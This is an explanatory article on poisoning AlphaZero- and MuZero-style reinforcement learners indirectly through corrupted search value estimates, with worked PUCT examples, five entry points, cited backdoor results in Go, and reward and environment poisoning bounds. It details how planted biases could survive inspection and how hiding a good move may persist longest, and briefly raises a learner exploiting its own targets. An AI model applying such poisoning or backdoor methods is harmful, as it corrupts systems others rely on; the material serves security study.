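# Indirect poisoning of a reinforcement learner through a planner's value estimates

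## Search results as training data, and what it means to manipulate them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a reward, such as the score in a video game or a win at chess. The model being trained, usually a neural network, is called the learner. In many game-playing systems, it takes in a situation and outputs a policy, which gives each possible action a probability, and a value estimate, which predicts the total future reward or the chance of winning from that situation.

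Some learners use a planner, also known as a search, which looks ahead through possible futures and returns the actions it prefers and a value for the present situation. A learner can use the search only to pick its next move. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which plays chess, shogi and Go, and its successor MuZero (2019) also train their networks on the search results. The network learns to imitate the search, and the next search uses the improved network.

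An unaltered trainer trains the network on false search results just as it does on true ones, so a person who can distort the search can distort what the network learns without directly changing its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), code or reward. Deliberately corrupting what a model learns from is usually called poisoning, and doing so through the planner is an indirect form of it.

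### How the search uses value estimates

Both systems use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures from the present situation, the root. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe the classic version. Each simulation starts at the root and follows branches that are already in the tree. When it reaches a situation that the tree does not yet contain, it adds that situation and plays the rest of the game out, in the plainest version with random moves. The result then travels back up the path. Every branch, meaning an action *a* in a situation *s*, keeps a visit count n(s,a) and a running total r(s,a) of the results below it. At each fork the simulation takes the branch with the highest score on this formula:

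UCT(s,a) = r(s,a) / n(s,a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(s,a) )

The first term is the average result so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as a branch gets more visits, so that the search returns to less-visited branches. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaZero drops the random play-outs. At the edge of the tree the network supplies a value estimate, the leaf evaluation, and that number travels up the tree where a game result would have. The network's policy steers the search as well. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the selection rule of MuZero, whose search closely follows AlphaZero's. The simulation takes the action with the highest

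Q(s,a) + P(s,a) · C · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where Q is the mean of the values found below the branch, P is the probability that the network's policy gives the action, N(s,a) counts visits to the branch, N(s) counts visits to all branches at that fork, and C is a factor that stays near 1.3 in a search of 800 simulations. A leaf value that is too high therefore lifts the average of the branches above it and draws more visits their way.

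Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, defend the averaging by arguing that a network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas the alpha-beta search of older chess programs carries the biggest error to the root. Their argument works when the network overrates some positions and underrates others. If it overrates every position of a certain type, the errors below a branch full of such positions are all positive, so averaging doesn't remove them.

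### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero produces its own training data by self-play, that is, by playing against itself. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The network takes a position *s* and outputs move probabilities **p** and a value *v*. At the very start its weights θ are random.
2. A search of 800 simulations runs from that position, with **p** and *v* as its guides. It ends with a visit count for each legal move and an average value at the root.
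3. The program draws a move from the visit counts, and does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules then give a result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win.
4. Each position becomes a training example, with the search's move distribution π and the result *z* attached.
5. The trainer adjusts the weights to bring **p** closer to π and *v* closer to *z*. The new weights go into the next games, and so into the next searches.

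The distribution π is the policy target, the set of probabilities that the network learns to reproduce. Its general form is

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T)

with the sum running over all actions *b*. T is a temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives plain visit shares, and lower temperatures exaggerate the lead of the favourite. Take three moves with 600, 150 and 50 visits. At T = 1 they get 75, 19 and 6 per cent. At T = 0.5 they get about 94, 6 and 1.

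Implementers disagree about where to apply the temperature. Schrittwieser and colleagues use it for choosing moves, and in Atari games they lower it from 1 to 0.25 as training goes on. A contributor to the forum thread *[ANN] Announcing AlphaZero.jl*, about an open-source version of the program, argues that it should affect only the choice of moves, that the training target should be the unmodified visit shares, and that the earlier AlphaGo Zero paper confusingly uses π for both. The difference matters because a low temperature in the target turns a modest skew in the visit counts into near-certainty in the data the learner trains on.

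The trainer minimises a loss with three terms:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The second, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third discourages large weights, and none of the three measures whether the search was right.

In AlphaZero, the policy target comes entirely from the search, while the value target *z* is the actual outcome of the game. A false leaf evaluation cannot change *z* directly, but it can affect *z* indirectly because the search chooses the moves that lead to the outcome. If the search wrongly avoids a strong move, few games will include that move, and the training data will contain little evidence of its strength. AlphaZero reduces this problem by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the root, which maintains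 some exploration.

The policy target also provides much more data than the outcome target. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, points out that the policy gets one sample per move, each a rich distribution over legal moves, while the outcome prediction gets only one independent sample per game, a noisy win or loss. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) also says that the scarcity of independent value targets slows learning. The system therefore gets much less training data from real game outcomes than from the search. Producing the search data also takes most of the hardware. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 chips of a newer generation to train the networks.

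### MuZero's value target

AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game to work out the position after each move, to tell when a game is over, and to score any finished game it reaches inside the tree. MuZero instead searches inside a learned world model, a simulator that predicts what follows from an action. Its search continues even past the end of a game, using the network's value there as it does everywhere else. Every number in MuZero's tree therefore comes from the network, whereas the rules supply the scores at some of AlphaZero's leaves.

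For games with points along the way, MuZero also changes the value target:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

Here the *u* terms are the rewards that the program observed over the next *n* steps, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less, and ν is the value that a search returned *n* steps later. Training one value estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. In Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues set *n* to 10 and γ to 0.997, so the target includes about 97 per cent of the later search value (0.997¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). If that search overestimates future rewards by 100 points, the target is about 97 points too high, even if the ten observed rewards are accurate.

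In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero learns from the final result, as AlphaZero does. The value target's exposure to manipulation therefore depends as much on the game and the settings as on the algorithm.

A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, reruns the search on old experience with the latest weights. The new search results serve as policy targets in 80 per cent of updates. The value target covers only five steps, ends with the value estimate of a recent copy of the network, and is weighted a quarter as heavily as the other targets. False policy targets from an old search do not last, because new ones replace them, but a network that has already learned a false value will use it to relabel sound old experience.

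### Expert iteration and a variant

Anthony and colleagues called the general pattern expert iteration. The learner is the apprentice and the planner is the expert. The apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert searches each position and records what it would do, and a new apprentice learns from those records. The new apprentice is then used in the search to make a stronger expert. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) presents AlphaZero alongside this scheme, with MCTS as the step that improves the policy.

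Their experiments with Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges, measured two links of the path. The first runs from search to learner. They trained a network on the visit shares n(s,a)/n(s) of searches with 10,000 simulations per move. After further batches of data, the network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. Visit shares also made a better target than the single chosen move, producing a network about 50 Elo points stronger with almost the same accuracy at predicting the search's choice. The second link runs back from learner to search. With the trained policy as a guide, the search won 97 per cent of games against the unguided version, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent.

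MuZero provides similar evidence. It played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's policy, and Schrittwieser and colleagues take this to mean that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. All of these results come from sound searches, not corrupted ones, but they establish the two conditions an indirect attack would need, that the network copies the search closely and that the copy has a large effect on the next search.

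Visit counts are not the only search statistic that can serve as a policy target. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, object that MCTS visits some moves merely to explore them, so that a network trained on visit counts learns to explore too. They wanted policies from which people could read off strategies, and exploration is clutter for that purpose. Their method stores the search's value estimate Q for every legal move and shifts probability towards moves with high values, along the gradient

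Σ ∇π(s,a) · Q(s,a)

with the sum running over the legal moves. The resulting policies were at least as strong as the standard kind across a range of board games, and less scattered. For a poisoner the difference is one of plumbing. In AlphaZero a false value must first attract visits before it shows up in the policy target, whereas in this variant it goes into the policy update as a number.

### Direct and indirect manipulation

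An attacker can manipulate the learner directly by changing its weights, its training code or its finished training examples. They can also manipulate it indirectly by changing something the planner relies on. The planner then produces false targets and the trainer uses them to update the learner, even though the planner and trainer are themselves unaltered.

There is a direct example in Go. Shen and Xia (2020), in *AI Data poisoning attack*, took the network of SAI, an open-source program built on the AlphaGo Zero method, and trained it further on 4,511 records of games between people and computers, mixed with 150 doctored records. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If Black opened a six-move sequence in the centre of the board, White was to answer with moves the attackers had chosen. It did so about 50 to 60 per cent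 of the time. The backdoored program won eight of ten games against a cleanly trained version, which is too small a sample to judge its strength well but does show that the attack had not crippled it.

In a simpler test, meant only to change how the network evaluated a pattern, Shen and Xia report that 150 poisoned records (3.2 per cent of the data) worked and 149 did not. Such a sharp threshold looks more like an accident of one training run than a general rule. A more informative result came when they designed a sequence in which White had to abandon stones. The success rate fell to 20 to 25 per cent, which they attribute to the tree search looking ahead and finding the loss. A search can partly correct a poisoned network when the refutation is close enough to find.

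A Go project that rents a server to compute its leaf evaluations could be poisoned indirectly if the server's operator added 0.3 to the value of every position containing a certain shape. The intact search code would average these values and so visit moves that lead to the shape more often. The project would store the visit counts, and the trainer would fit the network to them. Comparing the training code and the rules with the originals would reveal no difference, and the weights would be exactly those that correct training on these examples produces.

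A distortion can enter at five places, in this order along the path:

1. The reward or the simulator. If the code for the rules scores a drawn position as a win, the search plans for a different game and the recorded result is wrong as well. In MuZero this point extends to whatever experience taught the world model.
2. The leaf evaluation, as in the rented server.
3. The search statistics, meaning the visit counts and averages at each branch. A fault that credits a result to the wrong player while the search updates its averages would belong here.
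4. The stored targets. MuZero keeps its latest million board games, or 125,000 stretches of Atari play, in a buffer from which the trainer draws. Anthony and colleagues note that the plan for one position fits in well under a kilobyte, so many machines can search and send in their results over a slow connection. The trainer then depends on all of them.
5. The trainer itself: its loss, its code and the weights it writes. Backdoors in single components of a system, or in a model that has finished training, are the subject of *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025).

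By the definitions above, changes at the first three points are indirect and changes at the last two are direct. The fourth point, the training target, is harder to classify. Altering a target is direct from the learner's side, because it changes the examples that the trainer uses. But it leaves weights and code alone, just as altering a leaf evaluation does, and it would pass the same inspection. The difference between direct and indirect is therefore one of degree. A small change to the targets may be enough. AlphaZero's stored policy targets are demonstrations produced by a search, and *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra et al., 2025) found that minimal edits to a dataset of recorded demonstrations could plant a backdoor in learners that copy them without any reward.

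The points of intervention differ in how long a single change would probably last. An edit to a stored target falsifies one example, and the next unmanipulated search of a similar position produces a correct one. A biased evaluator falsifies every search that uses it, for as long as it stays in place. The difference narrows once the network has learned the false value, because its own estimates then guide the search.

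### Where a distortion comes from

Besides an attacker, another possible source is a compromised supplier. The people running the project may be honest but rely on a compromised simulator, pretrained network or rented machine. Security researchers treat this as a separate problem. *TrojanTO* (2025) cites a work titled *Beware untrusted simulators*, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) cites another on supply-chain backdoors in reinforcement learning.

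The third source is plain error. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) found that KataGo badly misjudges large circular groups of stones, and nothing suggests that anyone planted the mistake. The fourth is the learner itself. In AlphaZero, the network that learns also evaluates the leaves, so its outputs help shape its own future targets. Whether a learner could ever exploit that on purpose is a much more speculative question.

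Strictly speaking, a distortion is poisoning only if it is deliberate. Accidental errors spread by the same path, so studying them can show how far a false value spreads, but it shows little about how hard it would be for an attacker to insert a particular false value.

Work in this area uses terms such as "indirect" and "implicit" loosely. One work cited in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) has "implicit poisoning attacks" in its title, and uses the phrase for a two-agent setting in which the adversary attacks through its behaviour. Shen and Xia write of AI systems that obtain outside data "directly or indirectly", which refers to where the data come from. For learners trained on search results, a narrower sense matters, in which a manipulation is indirect if it reaches the learner through the output of a planner that is working as designed.

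### Published attacks

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an attacker poisons an AlphaZero- or MuZero-style learner through its search outputs. The closest work is by Shen and Xia, who doctored stored game records rather than search results. They trained on a fixed set of records and report no further self-play from the poisoned network, so their experiment does not show whether further self-play training would have amplified the backdoor or removed it.

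*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes an adversary that interferes with the environment during self-play, the first of the five entry points. It removes actions from learners while they train on small poker games, and this did lasting damage. In one run, the average reward fell from +0.13 before the attack to −1.0 over 10,000 episodes. The victims were Q-learning, its neural-network version DQN, and a method called NFSP. All three learn from experience without a tree search, so the attack did not pass through a planner.

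Other work attacks programs after training is over. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) reports an attack that adds two meaningless moves to a Go position, chosen so that a human player can still verify the right answer. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against the networks alone and more than 58 per cent of the time against agents that searched with 50 simulations. More simulations generally made the attack harder, and AlphaZero trains with 800. Even so, the result with 50 simulations shows that bad evaluations can mislead an agent that searches. If such positions came up in self-play, the program would store the misled search results as policy targets. Nobody has yet run that training to see how those targets affect the learner.

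## A worked example: one false value estimate in a small search tree

The selection rule of AlphaZero and MuZero goes by the name PUCT. In shorter notation, an action's score is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value below action a, and P(a) is the prior, the probability the network gives that action. N is the number of visits to the fork, n(a) is the number of visits to the action, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

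Suppose a position has two moves. Move A wins 60 per cent of the time and move B 40 per cent, so their true values are 0.6 and 0.4. The network gives each move a prior of 0.5. The constant c is 1, and the search runs 100 simulations.

Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, so the leading move collects visits until its score drops to the level of the other. By the end the two scores are nearly equal. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, turn this into a shortcut: to find the visit shares without running the search, set the scores equal and solve. Here that means

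0.6 + 5 / (1 + n(A)) = 0.4 + 5 / (1 + n(B)), with n(A) + n(B) = 100

The solution gives A about 82 visits and B about 18, and both moves then score 0.66.

This treats the two action values as fixed from the start. In a real search they change with every new leaf, so the figures here and below are approximations. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, derive the same balance and show how closely actual visit counts follow it. If the values of the k actions and the balanced shares don't change, the visit shares after N simulations differ from the balanced shares by at most (k − 1)/(k + N). With two actions and 100 simulations, that is about one percentage point.

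The percentages also depend on the scale. Frankston and Howard have a similar example with two slot machines, which pay +1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 respectively and otherwise −1. The average payouts are 0.2 and −0.2, a gap of 0.4 instead of 0.2. With c = 1, the worse option would get only 10 per cent of 100 visits. Its share shrinks in proportion to 1/√N but never reaches zero.

### Poisoning the evaluation and repairing it

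Suppose the evaluator adds 0.3 to every position below B. Inflating a single position would have little effect, because its own evaluation enters the averages only once and later simulations go past it. Frankston and Howard work through a small tree in which a position is worth 2 with best play but the network values it at 0. Of the 501 simulations that reach it, one records the false zero and the other 500 end in finished games, so the search estimates its value at close to 2. An evaluator has to be wrong across a region of the tree to do lasting damage, as the rented server in the Go example would be.

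The inflated estimate makes B appear to be worth 0.7, and the search shifts to 71 visits for B and 29 for A. These visit shares become the policy target. If the learner copies the target exactly, they also become the priors for the next search. The table shows this loop for two poisoned rounds, after which someone repairs the evaluator.

| Round | Evaluation below B | Prior for B | Visits to B | Value at the root | True worth of the visit mix |
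|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 too high | 50% | 71% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.3 too high | 71% | 85% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 3 | correct | 85% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | correct | 37% | 13% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | correct | 13% | 3% | 0.59 | 0.59 |

An unpoisoned loop would have given B 18 per cent in the first round, 5 per cent in the second and 1 per cent in the third. In the poisoned loop, B still gets 37 per cent in the first search after the repair, about twice its share in an unpoisoned search with a uniform prior. The evaluation is correct by then, so the excess comes entirely from the prior that the network learned from the two poisoned searches.

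Real learners don't copy their targets exactly. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a helpful change to the search ends up in the weights. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Go and on Gomoku (five in a row). During self-play, a rule-based module raised the priors of urgent tactical moves at the root of each search. The module gave the network no input and did not alter its value estimates. After 40 rounds, they switched the module off and counted how often the program still found a forced defence. In Go, it did so 33.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for a program trained without the module. In Gomoku, the rates were 26.3 and 13.8 per cent. With the module back on, both programs found nearly every defence.

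So part of the lesson, but not all of it, got into the weights. On shapes that had not come up in training, the advantage fell from 17.3 percentage points to 1.3. Partial copying slows the poisoned loop but does not stop it. If the learner in the example moved only halfway towards its first target, the second search would give B 79 per cent of the visits instead of 85.

There is also evidence for the earlier link, from leaf evaluations to the result of the search. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) kept AlphaZero's policy and search but replaced the values at the leaves with more accurate ones from another network. In Connect Four and in Hex on a 7×7 board, the program then made fewer mistakes against a perfect opponent at every number of simulations they tried. A similar swap strengthened a separately trained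 program at Othello and 9×9 Go. Together with the experiment by Li and colleagues, this shows that a change at one end of each link affects the other. But both experiments improved the search, and neither shows how a learner responds to a deliberately false evaluator.

### How much of the error reaches the root

The value at the root is an average over all simulations. If a share w of them ends in positions that the evaluator overrates by δ, the root value exceeds the true worth of those same visits by

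error = δ · w

In round 1 that is 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.21, the difference between 0.67 and 0.46. A clean search gives a root value of 0.56, so anyone watching only that value would see a rise of 0.11, about half of the error. The rest is hidden because most of the search's visits now go to a worse move.

The share w varies because PUCT sends more visits where the average is higher. Inflating B by 0.1 raises its share from 18 to 29 per cent, by 0.2 to 50 per cent, and by 0.3 to 71 per cent. Tripling the inflation from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore multiplies the error at the root by more than seven. An underestimate lowers the share, so if the evaluator marks B down by 0.3, B gets only 8 per cent of the visits and the root is off by 0.02. A network's errors are not random, and this matters because the search visits overestimates more than underestimates, even if both are equally common at the leaves.

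Running more simulations doesn't help when all of them end inside the misjudged region. The exploration bonus shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on its values and less on its priors, as Grill and colleagues point out. Raising the number of simulations from 100 to 10,000 concentrates the visits further on one move, whether or not the search is poisoned. At 10,000, a clean search gives B, the wrong move, about 2 per cent of the visits, and a poisoned search gives it 95 per cent.

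Grill and colleagues propose training on the balanced shares instead of the visit counts, partly because the shares respond at once when a search finds a promising new leaf, while the visit counts can take many more simulations to reflect it. This is an advantage when the evaluations are accurate. But a false value discovered late in a search would also affect the policy target immediately, whereas it would have changed the visit counts only slightly.

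### Looking further ahead

Look-ahead can shrink an evaluation error if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, prove a bound for a search that looks exactly H steps ahead:

expected error at the root ≤ γ^H · ε₀ + (a term that shrinks as simulations increase)

Here γ is the discount per step and ε₀ is the evaluator's largest error in any situation. The first term comes from the evaluator, and more simulations at the same depth don't remove it. The last term comes from the search itself and shrinks toward zero as the number of simulations n grows, at best like 1/√n.

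For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the factor is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so an evaluation error of 0.3 can still be 0.27 at the root. The search would have to go 69 steps deep to halve the error, or about 231 steps with the discount of 0.997 that MuZero uses in Atari games.

Chess, shogi and Go have no discount. A win on move 80 is worth as much as a win on move 30, so γ is 1, the factor γ^H is 1 at every depth, and the error need not shrink. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires γ below 1. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020) extends the guarantees to games in which two players alternate, but alternating turns doesn't remove the need for a discount. Searching to the end of a board game does help, because the rules then give the true score. Boige and colleagues note that exact value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes every position's value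 from the positions one move later, finds the true values of a game of at most h moves after h passes, whatever values it started from. A search can get that far in an endgame, but not from the opening of a Go game.

The bound is a worst case. With no discount, it would allow an error of 0.3 in the example, but the poisoned root value of 0.67 is only 0.07 above the 0.6 that best play is worth. B started 0.2 below A, so most of the inflation went to making up that difference. The theorem also assumes deterministic moves and an exploration bonus that grows with N^(1/4)/√n(a) instead of PUCT's √N/n(a). Shah and colleagues consider the two bonuses qualitatively similar, but their proof does not cover AlphaZero.

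### Averages and maxima

AlphaZero's search passes averages up the tree. Soemers and colleagues explain that such an average estimates the value of the mix of moves the search tried, including exploratory ones, so even the clean search gives 0.56 for a position that is worth 0.6 if the player chooses A.

A search could instead pass up the value of the best move. Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the trade-off: averages come out too low, while maxima come out too high because they pick up whichever estimate happens to be most inflated. They suggest a compromise, the power mean

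V = ( Σ (n(a)/N) · Q(a)^p )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. In the poisoned example, the choice of p barely matters because most visits already go to B. The average is 0.67 and the maximum is 0.70.

The choice between a maximum and an average matters more when the false region is small. Suppose B leads to twenty positions among which the same player chooses, all truly worth 0.4, and the evaluator inflates only one of them (and whatever follows it) to 0.7. A maximum gives B the full 0.7 as soon as the search has looked at that position. An average would give 0.415 if the visits were even, but the search visits the inflated position more often. By the same balance arithmetic, about 88 of B's first 100 visits go to that position, which raises B's average to 0.66. Averaging delays the effect of a small false region, and in a short search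 the delay may be enough to keep the false value from changing the result.

An opponent's choice of moves offers better protection. A position that the evaluator overrates for one player looks bad to the other, who avoids it. If the opponent has two equally good replies and one leads into a region that the evaluator overrates by 0.3 for the first player, only 13 of 100 simulations take that reply. An overestimate is therefore effective only where the opponent can't avoid it. Single-player games, including most Atari games, lack this protection.

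Averaging does seem to work for errors that nobody planted. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) compared MuZero's value errors with and without averaging over deeper parts of the tree. In Go, the averaged values were significantly more accurate, and in Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2 instead of growing.

Results from Boige and colleagues suggest that averaging values is not always better than taking the maximum. They trained a network without tree search, using the maximum value one move ahead as its target. In Connect Four and Hex, where a perfect solver supplies the true values, this network's estimates were more accurate than AlphaZero's, and all 20 training runs in each game were stable. They hypothesize that an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier, so errors alternate in sign instead of accumulating.

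That argument wouldn't apply to a consistent bias toward one player, because it concerns errors that favour whichever player is about to move. An evaluator that favours White in every position overrates positions where White is to move and underrates those where Black is to move. When the backup reverses the sign of Black's values, both errors favour White, so the bias isn't reduced as it moves up the tree.

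### When the loop corrects itself

AlphaZero's value target is the result of the game, so the loop can correct the error. The poisoned search leads the program to play B, which loses 60 per cent of the time. If the false estimate came from the learner's own network, training moves it from 0.7 towards 0.4. Individual results are noisy, but fifty independent games through B would give an average of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.07, much smaller than the error of 0.3 in the estimate.

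The correction depends on the value target. *A0C* (2018), a version of AlphaZero for continuous actions such as steering angles, takes its target from the values at the root of the search because game results, although unbiased, vary so much. In round 1 of the example, real games with moves chosen in proportion to visit counts would average 0.46, while the search's average at the root is 0.67. Training on game results would therefore push the learner's estimate for the position below 0.5, whereas training on the search average would push it well above 0.5.

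Game results can correct a move's value only if the program plays that move, so some false values last much longer than others. If the evaluator instead leaves B alone and marks A down from 0.6 to 0.3, the gap is again 0.1 in B's favour, so B again gets 71 per cent of the visits and the policy target is the same. But the program now avoids the move it has misjudged. If it draws its moves from the visit shares, it plays A in 29 per cent of games, then 15, then 7, as the prior shifts further towards B. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* describes the usual arrangement, in which the program draws moves this way only near the start of a game and then always plays the most-visited one. Later in the game it would never play A, so no result would contradict the false estimate. On this arithmetic, an attacker would do better to hide a good move than to promote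 a bad one, though nobody appears to have tested this.

The same problem affects positions deep in the tree. A search evaluates many positions that neither side goes on to play, and their values influence the policy target without being checked against the result of a real game. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, argues from Leela Chess Zero games that ordinary PUCT self-play seldom reaches the positions that the network judges badly. His evidence is a quick scan of games, so it supports the general claim better than any estimate of how rare these positions are.

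Even playing the position out may not correct the estimate. Both sides in self-play use the same network, and if neither side can punish B, the results will make B look sound. Go programs, for example, kept misjudging circular groups through millions of self-play games. The search must also use the corrected estimate. If the leaf values come from a rented server, game results improve the learner's own value estimate, but the search keeps using the server's, so the policy targets stay false.

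When the value target is itself a search value, any correction has to come from rewards or final scores elsewhere in the chain. This can work. Boige and colleagues' network never trained on the result of a whole game, but the moves that ended a game carried a true score, and accurate values spread backwards from there. Shah and colleagues prove that, when future rewards are discounted, alternating search and learning reduces the error if the learner samples situations from everywhere, not just those its own play reaches.

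Their bound also gives a rough comparison between a one-time false estimate and a permanent one. With γ = 0.99, a search depth of 10 and a learner that copies every search value exactly, a one-time error shrinks by at least about a tenth each round and falls to half its size or less after about seven rounds. If the evaluator adds the same bias every round, the learner's error can grow to about 9.5 times that bias under the bound. Without a discount (γ = 1), the bound sets no limit on the error, and only real results can stop it from growing.

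## Poisoned rewards and partners: an honest planner solves the wrong problem

The worked example corrupted the value estimates at the leaves. An attacker can also start earlier, by corrupting the rewards or the rules for what follows an action. The planner then finds the best policy for the wrong problem. For these attacks, proofs as well as experiments show when an attacker can make the learner adopt a policy chosen in advance, and roughly how much tampering that takes.

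Most of the proofs concern learners much simpler than AlphaZero. The basic learner works with finite sets of actions and situations, called states. From recorded experience, it estimates the reward for each action in each state and the probability of each next state. It then computes the exact best policy for those estimates and adopts it. It doesn't use a tree or leaf evaluation, or train a network to imitate the planner.

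### The attacker's optimisation problem

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, consider an attacker who edits a fixed set of records before the learner sees them. Each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The attacker knows the records and the learner's method, but changes only the rewards. They pick a target policy π† and look for the smallest edit that makes it the best policy by a margin ε:

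minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to

- R(s,a) = the average poisoned reward on record for action a in state s
- Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) · Q(s′, π†(s′)), summed over next states s′
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + ε for every other action a

The original rewards are r⁰ and the poisoned ones are r. The bars measure the size of the edit, for instance by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The first condition describes how the learner estimates rewards. The second gives the value of taking action a once and following the target policy afterwards, where P is the learner's estimate of the transition probabilities. The third requires the target action to have the highest value in every state. All three are linear, so standard software can find the smallest edit that satisfies them.

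A solution always exists if the attacker can set rewards to any number. If the target action in each state is to have value ε and every other action value 0, the rewards that produce those values are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest. An exact planner with these rewards will choose the target policy in any problem of this kind.

### A two-action example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the attack with two states, A and B. In each, the learner can stay or move to the other. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and the discount γ is 0.9. A learner that always stays gets a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Moving once and then staying gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the best policy is to always stay.

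The data contain one record of each action in each state, four in all. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a margin of 1. The cheapest edit swaps the rewards:

| Action | True reward | True value | Poisoned reward | Poisoned value | Shaped reward | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | −1 | −1 |

Each of the four rewards changes by 1, so the edit has size √4 = 2. The planner still values both states at 10, as it did before the attack, so a person who monitored only these values would see nothing wrong. But a learner that always moves earns 0 in the real environment.

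The last two columns show reward shaping, a standard way to speed up learning by adding a bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. Shaping also changes all four rewards by 1, the same size of edit as the attack, but staying remains best. We therefore can't tell whether an edit is harmful from its size alone.

Ma and colleagues also bound the cost of the cheapest attack. With the square-root measure,

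½(1 − γ) · Δ · √m ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · Δ · √T

where T is the number of records and m is the smallest number of records for any action in any state. Δ is the target action's largest deficit against the best alternative in the original data, plus ε. In the example Δ is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 3.8.

The factor 1 − γ makes the lower bound weak for long tasks. A constant change in reward accumulates over future steps, to 10 times its size at γ = 0.9 and about 333 times at MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997. At that discount the lower bound is only 0.0015 · Δ · √m, which rules out very few attacks.

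In the larger experiments, the edits were often small compared with the original rewards. One learner was trained to control a simulated vehicle from 400 records. An edit of size 0.73, against original rewards of size 112.94, made it drive to a destination the attacker chose. In a grid world, an edit of size 2.64, against original rewards of size 21.61, sent the learner down a lower-reward path.

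### Changing what follows an action

An attacker may find it easier to alter the consequences of an action than its reward. In a stock-keeping problem, for example, an attacker could change how much stock is left tomorrow by influencing customer demand. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, study both kinds of attack on a learner that maximises its undiscounted average reward per step. The attacker must know the original environment but not the learner's algorithm, as long as the learner finds the best policy for whatever environment it faces.

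The target policy has to beat every other policy, and with 100 states and two actions there are about 10³⁰ of them. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it only needs to beat its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state. That leaves 100 comparisons. For a neighbour that takes action a in state s, the required change is

χ(s,a) = (ρ(neighbour) − ρ(target) + ε) / μ(s), or 0 if this is negative

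where ρ is a policy's average reward per step and μ(s) is the share of time that the neighbour spends in s. Suppose the neighbour earns 0.2 more per step, visits the state 10 per cent of the time, and the attacker wants a margin of 0.1. Then χ is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. Lowering the reward of that one action by 3 is enough to put the neighbour behind by the margin. Doing this for every neighbour always works, so the combined size of these changes is an upper bound on the attack's cost. The lower bound is the largest χ times α/2, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the possible next states overlap across states and actions.

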